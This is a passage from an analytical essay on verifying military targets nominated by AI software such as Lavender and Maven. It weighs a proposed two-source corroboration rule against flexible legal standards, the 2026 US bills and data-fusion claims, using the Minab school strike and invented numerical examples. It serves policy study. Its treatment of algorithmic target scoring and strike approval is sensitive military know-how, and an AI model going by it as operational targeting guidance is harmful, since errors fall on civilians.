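1. This rule applies to every person, building or vehicle that software has scored, ranked or flagged, even if an analyst later nominates it by hand.
2. Before approval, the target folder must contain at least two pieces of outside evidence that the target is lawful, from two different sources.
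3. Outside evidence must come from a collection discipline that the software did not use for this target. A review of the software's data does not count. Nor does a trait that is common among civilians whom the software could mistake for fighters.
4. At the time of the strike, the outside evidence that the target is lawful must be less than 30 days old. Evidence of a person's location must be less than an hour old.
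5. Only the commander of the whole operation may waive the rule. The waiver must be in writing, name one target, give a reason and expire after 24 hours.
6. The folder must record the score, the threshold, the version of the model, the origin and date of each piece of evidence, and any evidence that points the other way. The unit must add the result of the strike and keep the folders of rejected targets.

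The first clause covers targets that analysts nominate by hand, because an analyst might see a man on the software's list and then report him as someone found without it. The rule would work only if every report showed where software had contributed, and the Israeli reports to senior commanders reportedly did not show this.

If only one piece of outside evidence were required, the case against a man could rest on the model and a single informant with a grudge. Requiring two makes that less likely but takes longer. One captured membership list could also be stronger evidence than two vague denunciations, so the third clause matters at least as much as the number. Its ban on disciplines that the software has already used would sometimes exclude good evidence, such as a newly intercepted call in which a commander gives the driver orders. A drafter could make an exception for such evidence, but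 that would also admit errors common to all phone evidence.

Different claims about a target go out of date at different speeds. A man can leave his house in minutes, but he is less likely to leave an armed group within a day. Intelligence about buildings needs a time limit too, even though they don't move. Central Command reportedly used outdated intelligence to create the coordinates for the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026).

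The limits on waivers are a response to +972's claim that the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. Under the fifth clause, a commander could not give such approval without signing thousands of separate waivers. Some urgent attacks would not need a waiver. Soldiers under fire from a building, for example, have seen how it is being used, so they already have evidence from outside the software.

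A count of supporting evidence leaves out any evidence against the nomination. Two informants might call the driver a fighter while a third, who works beside him, says that he only delivers flour. The folder would meet the requirement for two pieces, but the approving officer would still need to know what the third informant said. The sixth clause therefore includes contradicting evidence.

### The box-ticking objection

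Critics can reply that busy people will stop thinking once they have the required number of items. Analysts would look for the easiest items that qualify, and officers would approve any folder with two. The male-only check illustrates this danger, since it took seconds and put something new next to the score.

Time pressure strengthens the objection. Israel announced strikes on 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its air campaign in October 2023, or 36 an hour. Elliott guesses that perhaps ten military lawyers were available for targeting decisions at any one time, which would have allowed about 17 minutes per target if they had reviewed every one. Cox replied that not every file needs a lawyer, and Elliott accepted that the military had probably validated some of the targets earlier. But under that pressure, staff could easily come to treat the search for evidence as a form to fill in.

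Judgment without a number is subject to the same pressure and gives a reviewer less to examine. According to the Post, Israeli analysts took anywhere from three minutes to five hours to vet a recommended target, and a signature doesn't show how long the vetting took. Someone else can check an entry that names an informant and the date of his report, and an officer who invents such an entry can face punishment.

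Auditors can also look for signs that a check has become a formality. If a unit has tested a thousand nominations and its outside evidence has never contradicted the model, either the model is very accurate or the reviewers aren't really checking. To find out which, auditors could insert folders on people the army knows to be civilians, with safeguards to prevent any attack, and count how many the unit approves. They could run this test on a unit that has no fixed number of required sources, but the entries that a written rule requires would make it easier to see where the check failed.

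The soldier who spoke to the Post about Lavender said that some attacks went ahead with no corroboration at all, which is worse than a perfunctory check. A rule against approving incomplete folders would have stopped those attacks unless someone broke it or signed a waiver, and in either case there would have been a record of whom to question.

The critics are right that two pieces of evidence do not prove that a target is lawful. Two has to be a minimum, and an officer who has both pieces and still doubts that the driver is a fighter must be free to reject the target. To protect that freedom, commanders must not reward units for the number of targets they approve, the way quotas in the Phoenix program rewarded arrests.

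## The case for a legal standard without a fixed number

International law already requires attackers to check their targets, but it sets no minimum number of sources. Supporters of this flexible standard argue that any fixed number would be too low for some targets and too high for others.

### The duty to verify

Under Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch one must "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are military objectives and not civilians, civilian objects or anything under special protection. Switzerland and Austria argued at the drafting conference that only senior commanders could realistically do this. According to Sari, most states now reject that limit, and the British manual applies the duty to anyone with discretion over the attack, down to a single soldier.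 The duty therefore covers an officer who approves a target nominated by an algorithm.

The drafters deliberately left the steps open. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which prepared the draft, explained that each party should make the rule more precise to suit its own forces. One early version required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified a military objective, and the United Kingdom objected that such an absolute obligation was unrealistic. Under the final text, a commander who does everything feasible and still hits the wrong target has not broken the rule. Afghanistan regretted that the text did not give commanders in the field more specific guidance.

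This history explains why Article 57 contains no number, but it is not an argument against a state adopting one. A military that orders its staff to find two sources makes the rule more precise, as the ICRC expected.

"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Military considerations include the danger to troops who would have to gather more information and the other demands on drones and analysts. In the invented case of the delivery driver, asking an informant about him might be feasible in a quiet week but not during a siege.

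### Doubt and certainty

Under the Protocol, attackers must also treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about his status. A similar presumption protects objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as homes, schools and places of worship. According to the Danish Defence's military manual, this presumption does not cover a bridge built for general traffic. Where the presumption does apply, a commander can overcome it only with reasonable grounds to believe that the target is military.

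For other targets, the Danish manual uses a reasonable-commander test, which depends on whether a reasonable professional would have made the same decision in those circumstances. The test allows for two competent commanders judging the same situation differently. International judges used a similar test in the appeal of Radovan Karadžić, the wartime Bosnian Serb leader. They asked what an attacker could reasonably have believed on the information available to him, so later discoveries do not decide the matter.

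States disagree about how sure an attacker must be. According to Sari, Britain gives a target the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial. Norway requires that the target be more likely lawful than not, France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires an honest belief that goes beyond speculation. The ICRC's commentary tells commanders to seek more information even if they have only slight doubt, which many lawyers consider unrealistic.

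These differences could decide a case like the driver's. American intelligence agencies may call a judgment "likely" at a probability of only 55 per cent. A folder listing the driver as a "likely" member of the armed group could meet Norway's standard, but few people would call 55 per cent reasonable certainty. The evidence against him could also meet either standard with one source or fall short with three.

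The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol, but the duty to verify still binds them because it is also part of customary law, which applies to states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The United States accepts a customary duty to take feasible precautions to verify targets. Wolf thinks the customary rule probably covers wars against armed groups as well as wars between states.

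The presumption of civilian status is less settled outside the Protocol. The Pentagon's law of war manual once said that customary law contained no such presumption. Since July 2023 it has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Under the manual, being a male of military age is not enough to justify an attack, so the male-only check reported for Lavender would add little under American policy. Israel's Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the army needs thoroughly verified information about a civilian's identity and activity before it can treat him as taking a direct part in hostilities. The court called the army's burden of proof heavy but did not set a required number of sources.

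### Why leave the number open?

One good observation can be stronger evidence than two poor reports. The Danish manual gives the example of a patrol that comes under fire from a house, sees the muzzle flashes and shoots back. The soldiers have only their own observation, but nobody would expect them to get confirmation from an informant before firing.

The odds formula used earlier for the male-only check also shows that one source can be much stronger evidence than two. Suppose there is one fighter for every twenty civilians in a district. Two informants accuse a man, and each accusation is three times as likely to be made about a fighter as about a civilian. Even if the informants are independent, the odds rise only to 9 to 20, or a 31 per cent chance that he is a fighter. A clear view of a man firing at the patrol might be a thousand times as likely if he is a fighter as if he is a civilian.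 That one observation raises the odds to 50 to 1, or a 98 per cent chance. A rule that only required two sources would accept the informants' accusations and reject the direct observation.

Wolf contrasts proxy features, such as changing phones often, with legally determinative features, such as carrying munitions for an armed group, which make someone a lawful target. A flexible standard lets an officer give more weight to one sighting of a man carrying munitions than to many proxy features.

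A fixed number would also exclude some lawful targets. In Wolf's invented example of a software threshold, anyone who shows all of a model's features is 99 per cent likely to be a target, but only half of the real targets show them all. A rule that demands every feature would miss the other half. A second-source requirement can have the same effect, because some fighters live where the army has no informants. Nominations of fighters who avoid phones and strangers are probably the hardest to corroborate, and those fighters may be the most dangerous.

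The evidence available also differs greatly between targets. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) lists the five target types in US doctrine as facilities, individuals, virtual targets, equipment and organisations. An army may have studied a power station for ten years and have photographs, plans and staff lists, so two sources would be a low standard for such a target. A mobile launcher may appear on one sensor for a few minutes and then drive away.

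Sometimes a single sensor detects exactly what makes a target military. Sari gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles an area, compares radar emissions with a library of hostile air-defence signals and dives on a match. An air-defence radar's signal is much more direct evidence of its military role than a man's phone habits are of his.

Even counting a commander's sources can be hard. In another Danish example, an officer sees three people on slightly grainy drone video who seem to be setting up mortars. They are in a barren area often used to fire mortars at the Danish camp, and that morning's intelligence warned of new attacks by small groups. The officer could check further but would lose the chance to strike, and the manual treats the verification as sufficient. The morning warning supports the officer's reading of the video, but it did not mention these three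 people. A drafter of a fixed-number rule would have to decide whether the warning counted as a second source.

Most of these examples have little in common with the nominations that worry supporters of a fixed rule. A model that scores people from their records may nominate a man nobody has seen do anything hostile. If he is at home, an army can often wait for more evidence. The examples are a good reason to exempt observed attacks and fleeting military equipment from a two-source rule, but a weaker reason to drop the rule for people like the driver.

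### Wolf's test and a second source

Wolf considers a precaution feasible when its humanitarian benefit, mainly the civilians it would spare, outweighs its military drawbacks. These include delay, demands on analysts' time and the escape of lawful targets.

A rough calculation shows how this would work for a second source. Suppose software makes N nominations and a share f of them are civilians. A second source exposes a share d of those errors, but analysts cannot find one for a share r of the real fighters. Then

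civilians spared = N × f × d

fighters not attacked = N × (1 − f) × r.

Wolf compares a system that is wrong in 20% of its nominations with one that is wrong in 1%, and considers a precaution that halves the errors of each. For 1,000 nominations, the precaution would spare 100 civilians with the first system and 5 with the second. If analysts also failed to find a second source for one fighter in ten, the army would lose 80 targets with the first system and 99 with the second. The requirement looks much easier to justify for the less accurate system. These figures understate the benefit because they leave out relatives and neighbours who might die in a mistaken strike.

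Wolf's test does not set how many lost targets are worth accepting to spare one civilian, so two honest commanders could reach opposite conclusions from the same figures. But it implies that an army should know how often its software is wrong. Wolf lists measuring that error rate as the first possible precaution in choosing a model's features. Without the measurement, a commander has no good basis for claiming that a second source would spare too few people to be worth the delay.

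Weighing the burden of another check against the chance that it would clear the target could require more than two sources, or only one. If a payroll record would take a minute to check and might clear the driver, the officer should check it, even if the folder already contains two sources. If the only possible second source is a patrol through a minefield, the danger may be too great to justify sending it.

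An attack without independent corroboration must still satisfy distinction, the duty to tell military targets from civilians, and proportionality, which forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. Wolf notes that a state can decline a burdensome precaution only if the attack would meet these minimum standards without it. If a system has a very high error rate and its operators do not correct the errors, using it may amount to an indiscriminate attack. A commander could not excuse such an attack by showing that corroboration was burdensome.

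### Where corroboration belongs

Sari divides verification into four elements:

- Information gathering is the collection of evidence about the target and its surroundings.
- Reliability assessment is the judgment of how much that evidence can be trusted.
- Legal characterisation is the decision on whether the facts make the target lawful to attack.
- Individuation is confirmation that the person or object about to be hit is the one the earlier work was about.

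The Danish manual prefers several types of information that are independent of each other. Sari places this preference under information gathering, when staff build the target folder. But independence is a question of reliability, so someone has to examine where the evidence came from. The reviewer who checks the intelligence before validation is better placed than the staff who built the driver's folder to notice that it rests on one informant's tags.

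More witnesses cannot settle whether someone is a lawful target, as the dispute over targeting Afghan drug traffickers showed. Identifying the person also requires separate evidence, since a driver's brother may be carrying the driver's phone.

The division also limits what a model's general accuracy can prove. Sari argues that the duty attaches to the specific person or object, not to a category. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, appeal judges did not accept that the general character of the areas under fire made the attacks lawful. By the same reasoning, a model's record of being right nine times in ten would not by itself verify any particular nomination.

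The duty continues until the attack. Britain declared on joining the Protocol that commanders necessarily decide on the basis of information from all sources reasonably available to them at the time. On that understanding, an officer could not stop at two sources if a third was reasonably available and might contradict them.

### Vetting, validation and the weighing of sources

American doctrine separates the check on intelligence from the check on law. In vetting, experts from the wider intelligence community examine the evidence behind a proposed target. In validation, staff decide whether attacking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. A 2016 Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction, quoted by Aftergood, also requires a valid target's function to be tied to the commander's objectives. A building could therefore be lawful to attack but fail validation because destroying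 it would serve no purpose in the campaign. The instruction does not cover lethal operations by the CIA.

Before validation, staff must assemble a minimum set of information, including a description of the target, its significance and documentation of the sources. They choose weapons and aim points and estimate collateral damage later. Vetting would be a natural time to test whether the sources are independent, because outside experts have less reason to defend the target folder than the people who built it. But commanders do not always use vetting, and for fleeting targets there may be time for only a quick check.

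A good reviewer weighs what each source can show. A photograph captures one moment and can't show what is inside a building. An intercepted call shows what the speaker believes, which may be false. An informant may lie, and an enemy can plant material in public sources. The reviewer should also ask what else could explain the evidence and what new information would disprove the assessment. In the driver's case, these questions would lead the reviewer to the wholesaler's payroll.

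An American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows what can happen when a strike cell doesn't adequately test whether it has the wrong target. The cell told the officer who could approve the attack that it was more than reasonably certain it had found an Islamic State vehicle, based on a description of the vehicle, its routes and its starting point. The driver was an aid worker, and the strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The US Air Force's inspector general found that the cell had misinterpreted what it saw, partly because of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief.

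Both sides can use this case. The team had several pieces of evidence, so a rule that only counted them might have allowed the strike. But the team was working under a flexible standard, and its members became certain of something false. A requirement to look for evidence against the leading explanation would have addressed the mistake more directly than either approach.

### The American bills of 2026

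In 2026 several US senators proposed rules for military AI. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six bills, most of which treat human judgment as the main safeguard. A seventh proposal, an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly, became part of the Senate committee's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Provisions closest to target verification |
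|---|---|---|
| NDAA amendment | Kelly | Makes Pentagon Directive 3000.09, on human oversight of autonomous weapons, part of the law |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Training and system design that help commanders and operators understand a weapon and its context |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Further human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs; testing throughout a system's life |
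| Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act | Schiff | A designated human commander; operators who assess whether outputs comply with the law; records of target selection |
| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Evidence that AI systems used for force make no more errors than trained people; bans on certain uses |
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense (RAIDA) Act | Coons and Reed | Testing throughout a system's life; categories based on how much human judgment a use needs |
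| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness (WARP) Act | Kelly and Cotton | A study of how AI affects the skills and performance of military staff |

None of these provisions requires a second source or evidence from outside the software. In Just Security's discussion, independence means the operator's ability to judge a recommendation for himself. An officer could judge the driver's folder for himself without adding any evidence to it.

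Gillibrand's provision on uncertain outputs comes closest to requiring corroboration because it triggers a further review. But the reviewer could look at the same data, and a wrong output given with high confidence, such as the driver's score of 87, might not trigger a review at all. Schiff's bill provides for documentation of decisions and target selection for later review, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. This record-keeping would help an auditor see how many sources an officer had, but it does not specify how many the officer must obtain.

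Some of the proposals would also miss software that only nominates targets. Kelly's amendment concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets once someone has activated them. Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI* reports that Gillibrand's limits on weapons would not apply to semi-autonomous or defensive systems. Some of the arms control experts and advocates consulted for the article warned that such workarounds could weaken the new bills. A House subcommittee's language fits decision-support software much better, since it covers systems for target development and engagement recommendations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

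The word "verification" can mislead in these debates because it can refer to either models or targets. *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, an advocacy group's account by Rocco, welcomes Pentagon review and verification of AI models and a repository of system failures. Verifying a model means testing the software, and an officer who uses a well-tested model must still verify each target.

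By mid-November 2026, none of this had become law through the NDAA. Defense One (2026) reported that Gillibrand had introduced her bill in June without co-sponsors and planned to offer parts of it as amendments. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the NDAA on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The Senate committee approved its version 18 to 9 later that month. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that Kelly voted against the bill even though it contained his amendment. The amendment would in effect override President Trump's memorandum of 5 June, which ordered the Pentagon to remove unnecessary barriers to deploying AI rapidly and to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days.

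As of 17 November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a common text, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Disputes over defence spending and Iran made the outcome uncertain. Bills that do not pass lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Reed, who co-sponsored the RAIDA Act, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee in that Congress, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). He could then revive his proposal, though the provisions Just Security describes would not create a two-source rule.

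### Who sets the pace?

Critics of the flexible standard worry that as an army selects targets faster, less verification will count as "feasible". The United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran, according to Just Security. That is about one every 86 seconds, and ten times what the military could process before it had Maven, its AI-enabled targeting platform.

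Suppose a commander has 25 analysts who work eight hours a day and need an hour to find a second source for each target. They can corroborate 200 targets a day. If he orders 1,000 strikes in one day, he can say that a second source was not feasible for the other 800, but his decision to attack that many targets caused the shortage of analysts' time.

Under the Danish manual, time and circumstances affect how much checking a commander can do, but he must always reach the required degree of certainty. If he can't, the attack is unlawful. The commander with 800 uncorroborated targets may attack those for which one source gives enough certainty and must postpone the rest.

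The manual also distinguishes cases where the enemy forces a quick decision from those where the commander has time. In its example of the patrol under fire, the soldiers may shoot back after a very quick check. Once the shooting stops and the platoon commander considers calling an air strike on the house, he has more time, so he must verify more.

Wolf applies the duty even earlier, arguing that an army must take feasible precautions when it chooses how to classify targets. If a slower method makes fewer mistakes, commanders have to weigh the lives it would save before they adopt the faster one. They would then have to justify the pace of 1,000 targets a day as well as each approval made at that pace. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for prosecutors likewise concluded that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence. An army that buys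 software to find targets but hires nobody to check them has a weak case for claiming that checking is impossible.

These answers are sound as law, but they are hard to enforce. The required certainty varies between states, and the first person to decide whether it has been reached is often the commander who wants to attack. Lawyers also accept competing demands on analysts and drones as a legitimate reason to check less, and a large target list creates many such demands. An investigator who arrives a year later may find that the commander acted on an honest belief while headquarters was busy, but find little evidence of whether the commander could have taken more time. A military could make that question easier to answer without adopting a fixed number. For each nomination approved without outside evidence, it could require staff to record what evidence they could have looked for, how long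 the search would have taken and why the strike could not wait.

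## The case that data fusion already corroborates

Some supporters of data fusion believe that the software has already corroborated its own nominations. A nomination may draw on phone records, photographs and informants' reports, and if the software has compared them all, making an officer find another source seems like a waste of time. The shortage of analysts would also matter much less if these supporters were right.

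### What supporters claim

The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) calls Lavender a database that cross-references existing intelligence. Its other tool, Habsora, fuses separate datasets and suggests buildings and other objects for an analyst to investigate. The material can include satellite images, intercepted calls, informants' reports, captured documents and public information. The IDF argues that analysts make fewer mistakes when they can find the relevant parts more easily. According to NZ Herald, it told the Washington Post that the process becomes more accurate as the military gets better at compiling information. In a statement to the Associated Press, published by Fortune (2025), it said the tools produce targets faster "but not at the expense of accuracy".

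American officials describe the Maven Smart System in similar terms. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, and its main software contractor is the data analytics company Palantir. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Users can see drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Before Maven, analysts consulted several disconnected systems and sometimes printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, said people used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering the data and 3 per cent analysing it.

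Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven fuses work that used to take eight or nine systems into "a single visualization tool" (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said AI tools sift the data so that leaders can make better decisions quickly. Palantir also leaves the decision to people, and Louis Mosley, its head in the UK and Europe, told the BBC that responsibility "always remains with the military organization" (International Business Times, *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*).

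The claim that fusion has already corroborated a nomination is stronger than any of these statements, which do not rule out the need for further checking. It depends on how separate pieces of evidence combine.

### How weak evidence adds up

An indicator's likelihood ratio is the share of fighters who show it divided by the share of civilians who do. If 30 per cent of fighters and 10 per cent of civilians change phones often, the ratio is 3. The ratios of independent indicators multiply, so three indicators with a ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 27 to 1:

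odds of being a fighter after = odds before × 3 × 3 × 3 = odds before × 27.

Suppose again that a district has one fighter for every twenty civilians. A man who shows one of these indicators has a 13 per cent chance of being a fighter. If he shows all three, the chance is 57 per cent, and two more indicators of the same strength would raise it to 92 per cent. An officer might therefore be right to trust all five together, even though he would be right to reject any one of them alone.

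Software may also combine reports better than an officer, who might underreact to several weak ones, as Karvetski and Mandel's participants did to two graded reports.

But the multiplication works only if the indicators are independent both among fighters and among civilians. Suppose the district has 1,000 fighters and 20,000 civilians, and each indicator appears in 30 per cent of the fighters and 10 per cent of the civilians. The table compares independent indicators with a case in which one civilian in fifty shows all three because of his job, such as delivery driving.

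| Among civilians, the indicators are | Fighters with all three | Civilians with all three | Chance that a man with all three is a fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 27 | 20 | 57% |
| Linked by occupation | 27 | 400 | 6% |

Each indicator is equally common in both cases, but when an occupation links them, their combined ratio falls from 27 to 1.35, and they are almost worthless as evidence. An officer who hears only that three indicators agree can't tell which case he is dealing with.

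Supporters can reply that good software doesn't simply multiply. A model trained on enough delivery drivers can learn that these indicators tend to occur together and give the combination less weight. Engineers can also combine sources more cautiously when they don't know how much the sources overlap. These are good answers to the problem of occupation, provided the training data includes the drivers and labels them correctly. But a model can't learn a connection that its data doesn't record, such as the single informant behind the tags in the driver's folder.

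### One intercept, counted twice

Even if the software combines its evidence correctly, the officer may count some of it again. Suppose the army intercepts a call in which a member of the armed group seems to give the driver an order. Such a call is six times as likely if the driver is a fighter as if he is a civilian. The rest of the evidence, taken together, is ten times as likely if he is a fighter. The software starts with odds of 1 to 20 that he is a fighter, multiplies them by 6 and by 10, and arrives at odds of 3 to 1, or a 75 per cent chance.

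An analyst then puts the transcript of the call in the folder and labels it "SIGINT confirmation". The officer doesn't know that the score already includes the call, so he multiplies the odds by 6 again and gets 18 to 1, or 95 per cent. The transcript adds nothing new about the driver, so the correct figure is still 75 per cent. If the officer approves 100 folders like this one, he will expect about 5 of the targets to be civilians, but about 25 of them will be.

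The mistake is more serious if the speaker was talking to someone else. Without the call, the driver has only a 33 per cent chance of being a fighter, while the officer still believes the figure is 95 per cent.

Reading the transcript can still expose a mistake, such as a mistranslation. It can also add evidence if the software used only the time of the call and the two phone numbers, and nobody had yet listened to it.

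The IDF's published procedures allow this mistake. An analyst must independently examine a Habsora suggestion using the sources behind it, and additional sources "to the extent" that they are relevant. An analyst who decides that no other sources are relevant can therefore finish the review without adding any evidence.

The IDF also forbids its staff to use either tool as the sole basis for a target. But a folder containing a tool's suggestion and the intercepted call that produced it would seem to comply, even though the call is the only underlying evidence. The IDF itself says the tools generate no intelligence that an analyst couldn't otherwise access.

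### Display, score and search

"Fusion" describes software that does different jobs. Some software displays several sources side by side. *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*, by Bivens, quotes a demonstration in which Stanley said that Maven's users can "select-deselect" different types of data. An officer can switch between photographs and intercepts, see whether they agree and ask where each came from. If he finds that they are separate and support the same claim, he has corroborated the target, and the software has saved him time.

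Elliott similarly thinks Lavender and Habsora could give analysts a useful starting point if the military had enough people to study each recommendation, but he insists that aggregating data is not analysis. Cox, the former military lawyer who criticised his essay, defended "fusion cells", in which intelligence and operations staff work together. Such teams may catch errors because their members know different things, but that doesn't show that merged data is reliable.

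Showing an officer 179 sources on a map may not, by itself, make the officer much more accurate. The CIA chapter *Do You Really Need More Information?* (Center for the Study of Intelligence, 1999) questions the assumption that lack of information is the main obstacle to good intelligence judgments. According to Madhavarapu's slides of the same title, the experiments described in the chapter showed that additional information did not make experts in several fields more accurate, and that the experts had an imperfect understanding of which information they used. These findings are a weaker objection to software that merges the sources, because a model can apply the same weights to hundreds of items every time.

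Merging sources into a single score also hides disagreement between them. A man could score 87 because every source points weakly towards membership, or because one strong item outweighs several that suggest he is a civilian. The Post's informants described Lavender as producing a percentage score, whereas the IDF's description of a database sounds more like a tool for displaying the sources. The Post also reported that estimates from various algorithms fed into Habsora. An analyst who checked a Habsora suggestion against one of those estimates could count the same evidence twice without seeing any raw reports.

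Maven combines several of these functions. It displays feeds, and its image-recognition models label possible targets in yellow boxes, which users can validate. A correct label may still be little evidence of whether a target is lawful. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. The detection was correct, but it did not establish who was in the vehicle. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were on their way home after working at an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim of harm.

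Software can also search for evidence against striking a target. Palantir demonstrated two such tools in 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. Its Collateral Concern Check searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and other civilian sites. Target Workbench can scan videos, social media posts, aid workers' reports and other less organised material for signs of civilians. Users confirm or reject what it finds and can add the results to later checks.

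A search that finds no sign of error can be corroboration, but only if it would probably have exposed a mistake. Suppose a search exposes 80 per cent of wrongly listed buildings and raises a false alarm about 5 per cent of genuine targets. A clean result then multiplies the odds that a building is a genuine target by 0.95 / 0.20, or almost 5. If the data is so old that the search exposes only 10 per cent of wrongly listed buildings, a clean result barely raises the odds, multiplying them by about 1.06.

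The quality of Palantir's check depends heavily on its user, who chooses the radius, the number of checks and any datasets beyond the military's global No Strike List of protected sites. That list is part of every check but can be out of date. These tools also look mainly for civilians and civilian sites, so they might reveal a school beside the driver's house without revealing that he only delivers flour.

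### Maven after the Minab strike

In September 2026, Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review of the American strike on the school in Minab, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). Hindustan Times reports that officials told Bloomberg some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on AI, especially Maven, and had expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence as well as bring the evidence together.

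Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Even if that is right, it counts against treating Maven's output as already corroborated, because some users expected the software to perform a check that Palantir considered someone else's responsibility.

Palantir then built new tools that re-review the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, according to an unnamed source cited by Bloomberg. The source described what the tools are for, which is not evidence that they work. Their value will depend on the data they can access, because re-reading a target's file may expose two conflicting dates but can't reveal a school that nobody entered in the file or in any linked database.

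Supporters of fusion can fairly argue that the Minab school strike shows the harm of too little fusion. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) argues that AI can take in far more information than human-led systems and that even an internet search could have prevented the disaster. Some targeting experts want software to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps. Linking those sources to the target file would have brought in the kind of outside evidence that a corroboration rule requires. A drafter could therefore let software find the second source, as long as the software that nominated the target hadn't already used that source.

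### What supporters would have to show

An officer can rely on a score as a summary of the evidence only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90 in 100 of the people who score 90 per cent are fighters. Lavender's reported percentages may not be calibrated. Positive unlabeled learning, the technique that Human Rights Watch links to Lavender, can rank people by how closely they resemble known suspects, but turning the ranks into probabilities requires a separate estimate of how many fighters are in the population.

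Testers could check calibration by recording the scores first and then establishing whether each person was a fighter from evidence the software had not used. That evidence might include interviews on the ground or membership records captured later. The army's strike reports would be a poor test if staff recorded a dead man as a fighter because the software had nominated him. The sample should also include people with low scores and people whom officers refused to target, or the test will miss some of the software's errors.

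The sample would have to be fairly large. If testers checked 60 randomly chosen nominations and found no mistakes, they could be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below 5 per cent, but they could not rule out 3 or 4 per cent. They would also need to look separately at civilians whom the software might confuse with fighters. If 900 of the 1,000 people who score 90 are fighters, the score passes overall, even if 40 of the 50 delivery drivers among them are civilians.

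Little of the public evidence comes close to such a test. In its statement, the IDF claims that its tools reduce errors but gives no error rates. Two people told the Post that an audit had found one language-processing tool less accurate than a human officer would have been, but the audit concerned only that component. The most striking measure CSIS cites for Maven is productivity. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. CSIS infers that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour because people can validate its labels, but the exercise result doesn't show how often they do so or how often they are right.

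Military Times reports, from Defense Department data, that Maven can correctly identify objects about 60 per cent of the time. That is weak evidence of how often a complete target folder is right. RUSI judged in 2024 that Israel's use of AI in Gaza had been more about speed than accuracy. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early Maven AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia. The number of American strikes in Iraq and Syria that used Maven's algorithms remains classified, so accuracy is difficult to compare. Supporters of fusion therefore lack public proof that it makes targeting more accurate, though these gaps don't show that it makes targeting worse.

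If a system passed the test, an officer could reasonably treat its score as the combined weight of several sources. He would have even less reason to count those sources again, because the score would already include each at its proper weight. If his rules required 95 per cent certainty, he would still need evidence from outside the system to strike a man who scored 90.

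## How far a second source reduces wrongful strikes

A second source from outside the system can raise an officer's certainty from 90 per cent to well above 95, but only if it rarely repeats the software's mistakes. An invented example, used throughout this section, shows how much that condition matters.

Suppose software nominates 900 fighters and 100 civilians, so its precision is 90 per cent. The army asks a second source whether each person is a fighter and drops everyone the source does not confirm. The source confirms 80 per cent of the fighters and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the civilians. If its mistakes are independent of the software's, 720 fighters and 10 civilians stay on the list. Precision rises to 98.6 per cent, and the army approves 90 fewer civilians. It also drops 180 fighters whom the source could not confirm.

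Wolf uses "detection rate" to mean the share of false positives that a human operator catches. In the example, the second source catches 90 per cent of them, which is probably optimistic. The 100 civilians differ from typical residents because the software has already wrongly flagged each of them, and whatever caused that error may also cause an error in the second source.

### When both sources make the same mistake

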